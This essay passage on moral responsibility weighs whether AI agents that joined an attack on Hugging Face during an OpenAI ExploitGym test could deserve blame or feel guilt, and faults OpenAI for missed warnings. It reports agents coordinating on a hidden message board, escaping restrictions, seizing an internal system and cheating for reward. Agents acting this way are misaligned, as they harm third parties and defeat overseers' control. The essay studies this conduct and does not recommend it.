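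On List's view, the agents could have had alternatives even if the states of their computers fixed what they would do next, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we know only that an agent believes its task is impossible, wants to pass and has just heard about the attack. This description leaves open whether it will join. One agent may join and another with much the same beliefs and goals may refuse. A critic may object that the alternative appears only because we have left out the details. But List thinks we credit human beings with alternatives in the same way, so a critic who rejects his argument for machines will need a different argument to show that people have alternatives.

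Hakli and Mäkelä would still object that OpenAI gave the agents their goals. If we set that objection aside, we have good grounds to say that some of the July agents met all three conditions, at least to a degree. The first part of Collins's claim is therefore more plausible for these agents than for the machines she had in mind.

### Would an accurate report of guilt show that a machine feels it?

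On Collins's account, the agents could deserve blame only if they could feel that they had done wrong. The records contain pieces of what she calls moral self-awareness. Some agents thought of the attack as unethical, and they could certainly keep track of what they themselves had done. One wrote "We just poisoned ourselves" after coming across its flag.

Some agents apologised after setting off false alarms, telling the board that they had made a mistake and corrected it. One confessed that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Admitting a mistake and trying to limit the damage are part of what guilt does in people, so these agents had at least a fragment of functional guilt. But the apologies that METR describes were for inconveniencing other agents, and the same agents did nothing comparable for the company they were attacking.

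The agents' knowledge of themselves was also patchy. The agent that started the message board thought many others had discovered the method at the same time, and did not realise they had learned it from its messages.

To test self-knowledge properly, a researcher has to know a model's internal state without relying on its reports. She might find a state that normally accompanies text about the sea, strengthen it artificially, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In other trials, she would ask the same question without changing anything. If the model mentioned the sea only when she had strengthened that state, its answer would depend on its internal state and not merely on how people tend to answer such questions.

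A model that did well in this experiment could monitor some of its own states, but that would not show that it felt them. A phone can correctly report that its battery is at 9 per cent without feeling tired. A model might likewise report accurately that it was in the state that makes it apologise, yet feel nothing. Failing the test would not prove that a model felt nothing either, since a person can be angry while sincerely denying it.

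Ordinary statements about feelings are even weaker evidence, because language models learned to make them from people. An agent deciding whether to sacrifice its own run for the others wrote that it was doing an "emotional check" and recorded a gut feeling, although it has no gut. A person in its position might well have written the same words, which is enough to explain why the model did.

Those who think that feeling is a matter of function can look at what an agent does as well as what it says, because guilt makes it hard for people to keep doing what they feel guilty about. In most of the cases that METR found, an agent with scruples changed one step of its plan and continued the attack. This is some evidence against human-like guilt, but it is weaker because some people behave the same way.

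The second part of Collins's claim is therefore still in doubt. No one has shown that the July agents could feel they had done wrong, or that they could not. The abilities they showed in the incident are not good evidence about whether they feel anything. List wrote in 2021 that conscious AI was still very hypothetical.

### Responsible machines and responsible makers

Unlike Collins, List does not make responsibility depend on feeling. In 2021, he tentatively argued that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents. He later argued that they could also have free will, which he defines as acting on beliefs and desires, having alternatives to choose from and controlling what one does. He considers consciousness neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

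List says that free will in this sense is not enough for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have it, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. He also does not claim that any current machine has free will. But if some of the July agents chose to join the attack and could judge that it was wrong, they are serious candidates for responsibility on his view. Collins could agree that they had a duty to leave Hugging Face alone and still deny that anyone should resent them for breaking that duty.

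Other philosophers think that responsibility stays with the people who make and use such systems. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, describes what machines do as a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a machine that needs a person to start it may still make its own choices while running, just as a hibernating animal is an agent once it wakes up. In July, people at OpenAI started the agents, which then made their own plans for days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Nyholm's description is closer to what OpenAI should have done than to what it did.

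Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding standard for moral agency. He also observes that neither the companies, nor the developers who set up the tests, nor any other particular agent has had to answer for recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests we consider treating some AI systems as legal agents without assuming that they are moral ones. This might help a court decide who pays, but it would not settle whom Hugging Face's staff should resent.

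They have good reason to resent OpenAI. According to OpenAI's own report, around 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led the staff on duty to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It fixed the problem it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

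Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI concedes in its report that it could have responded more quickly to some of the early signals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intended) as much as of security. In its defence, OpenAI says that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that the incident arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But its staff had already seen agents exchange messages and escape their restrictions. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not understood what the message board meant, much as warnings about open bow doors did not reach the people at P&O who needed them.

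If the agents also deserve blame, that does not reduce the blame OpenAI deserves. Suppose a cleaning firm twice catches an employee stealing and then gives him the keys to your house. If he robs you, you can resent him for the theft and the firm for sending him, and neither can use the other as an excuse. Blame does not have to be a fixed amount to share out, although participants in the survey about Sparrow's bombing seemed to treat responsibility that way.

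Companies may still find it convenient if people think it does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) opens by describing how its models got round controls and took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is accurate, but OpenAI had chosen the tasks, reduced the safeguards and unintentionally rewarded similar models for cheating. Hugging Face's staff can resent OpenAI for that without first deciding whether a language model can feel guilty. OpenAI employs people who can feel guilty, so it is a fitting target of blame even on Collins's account.
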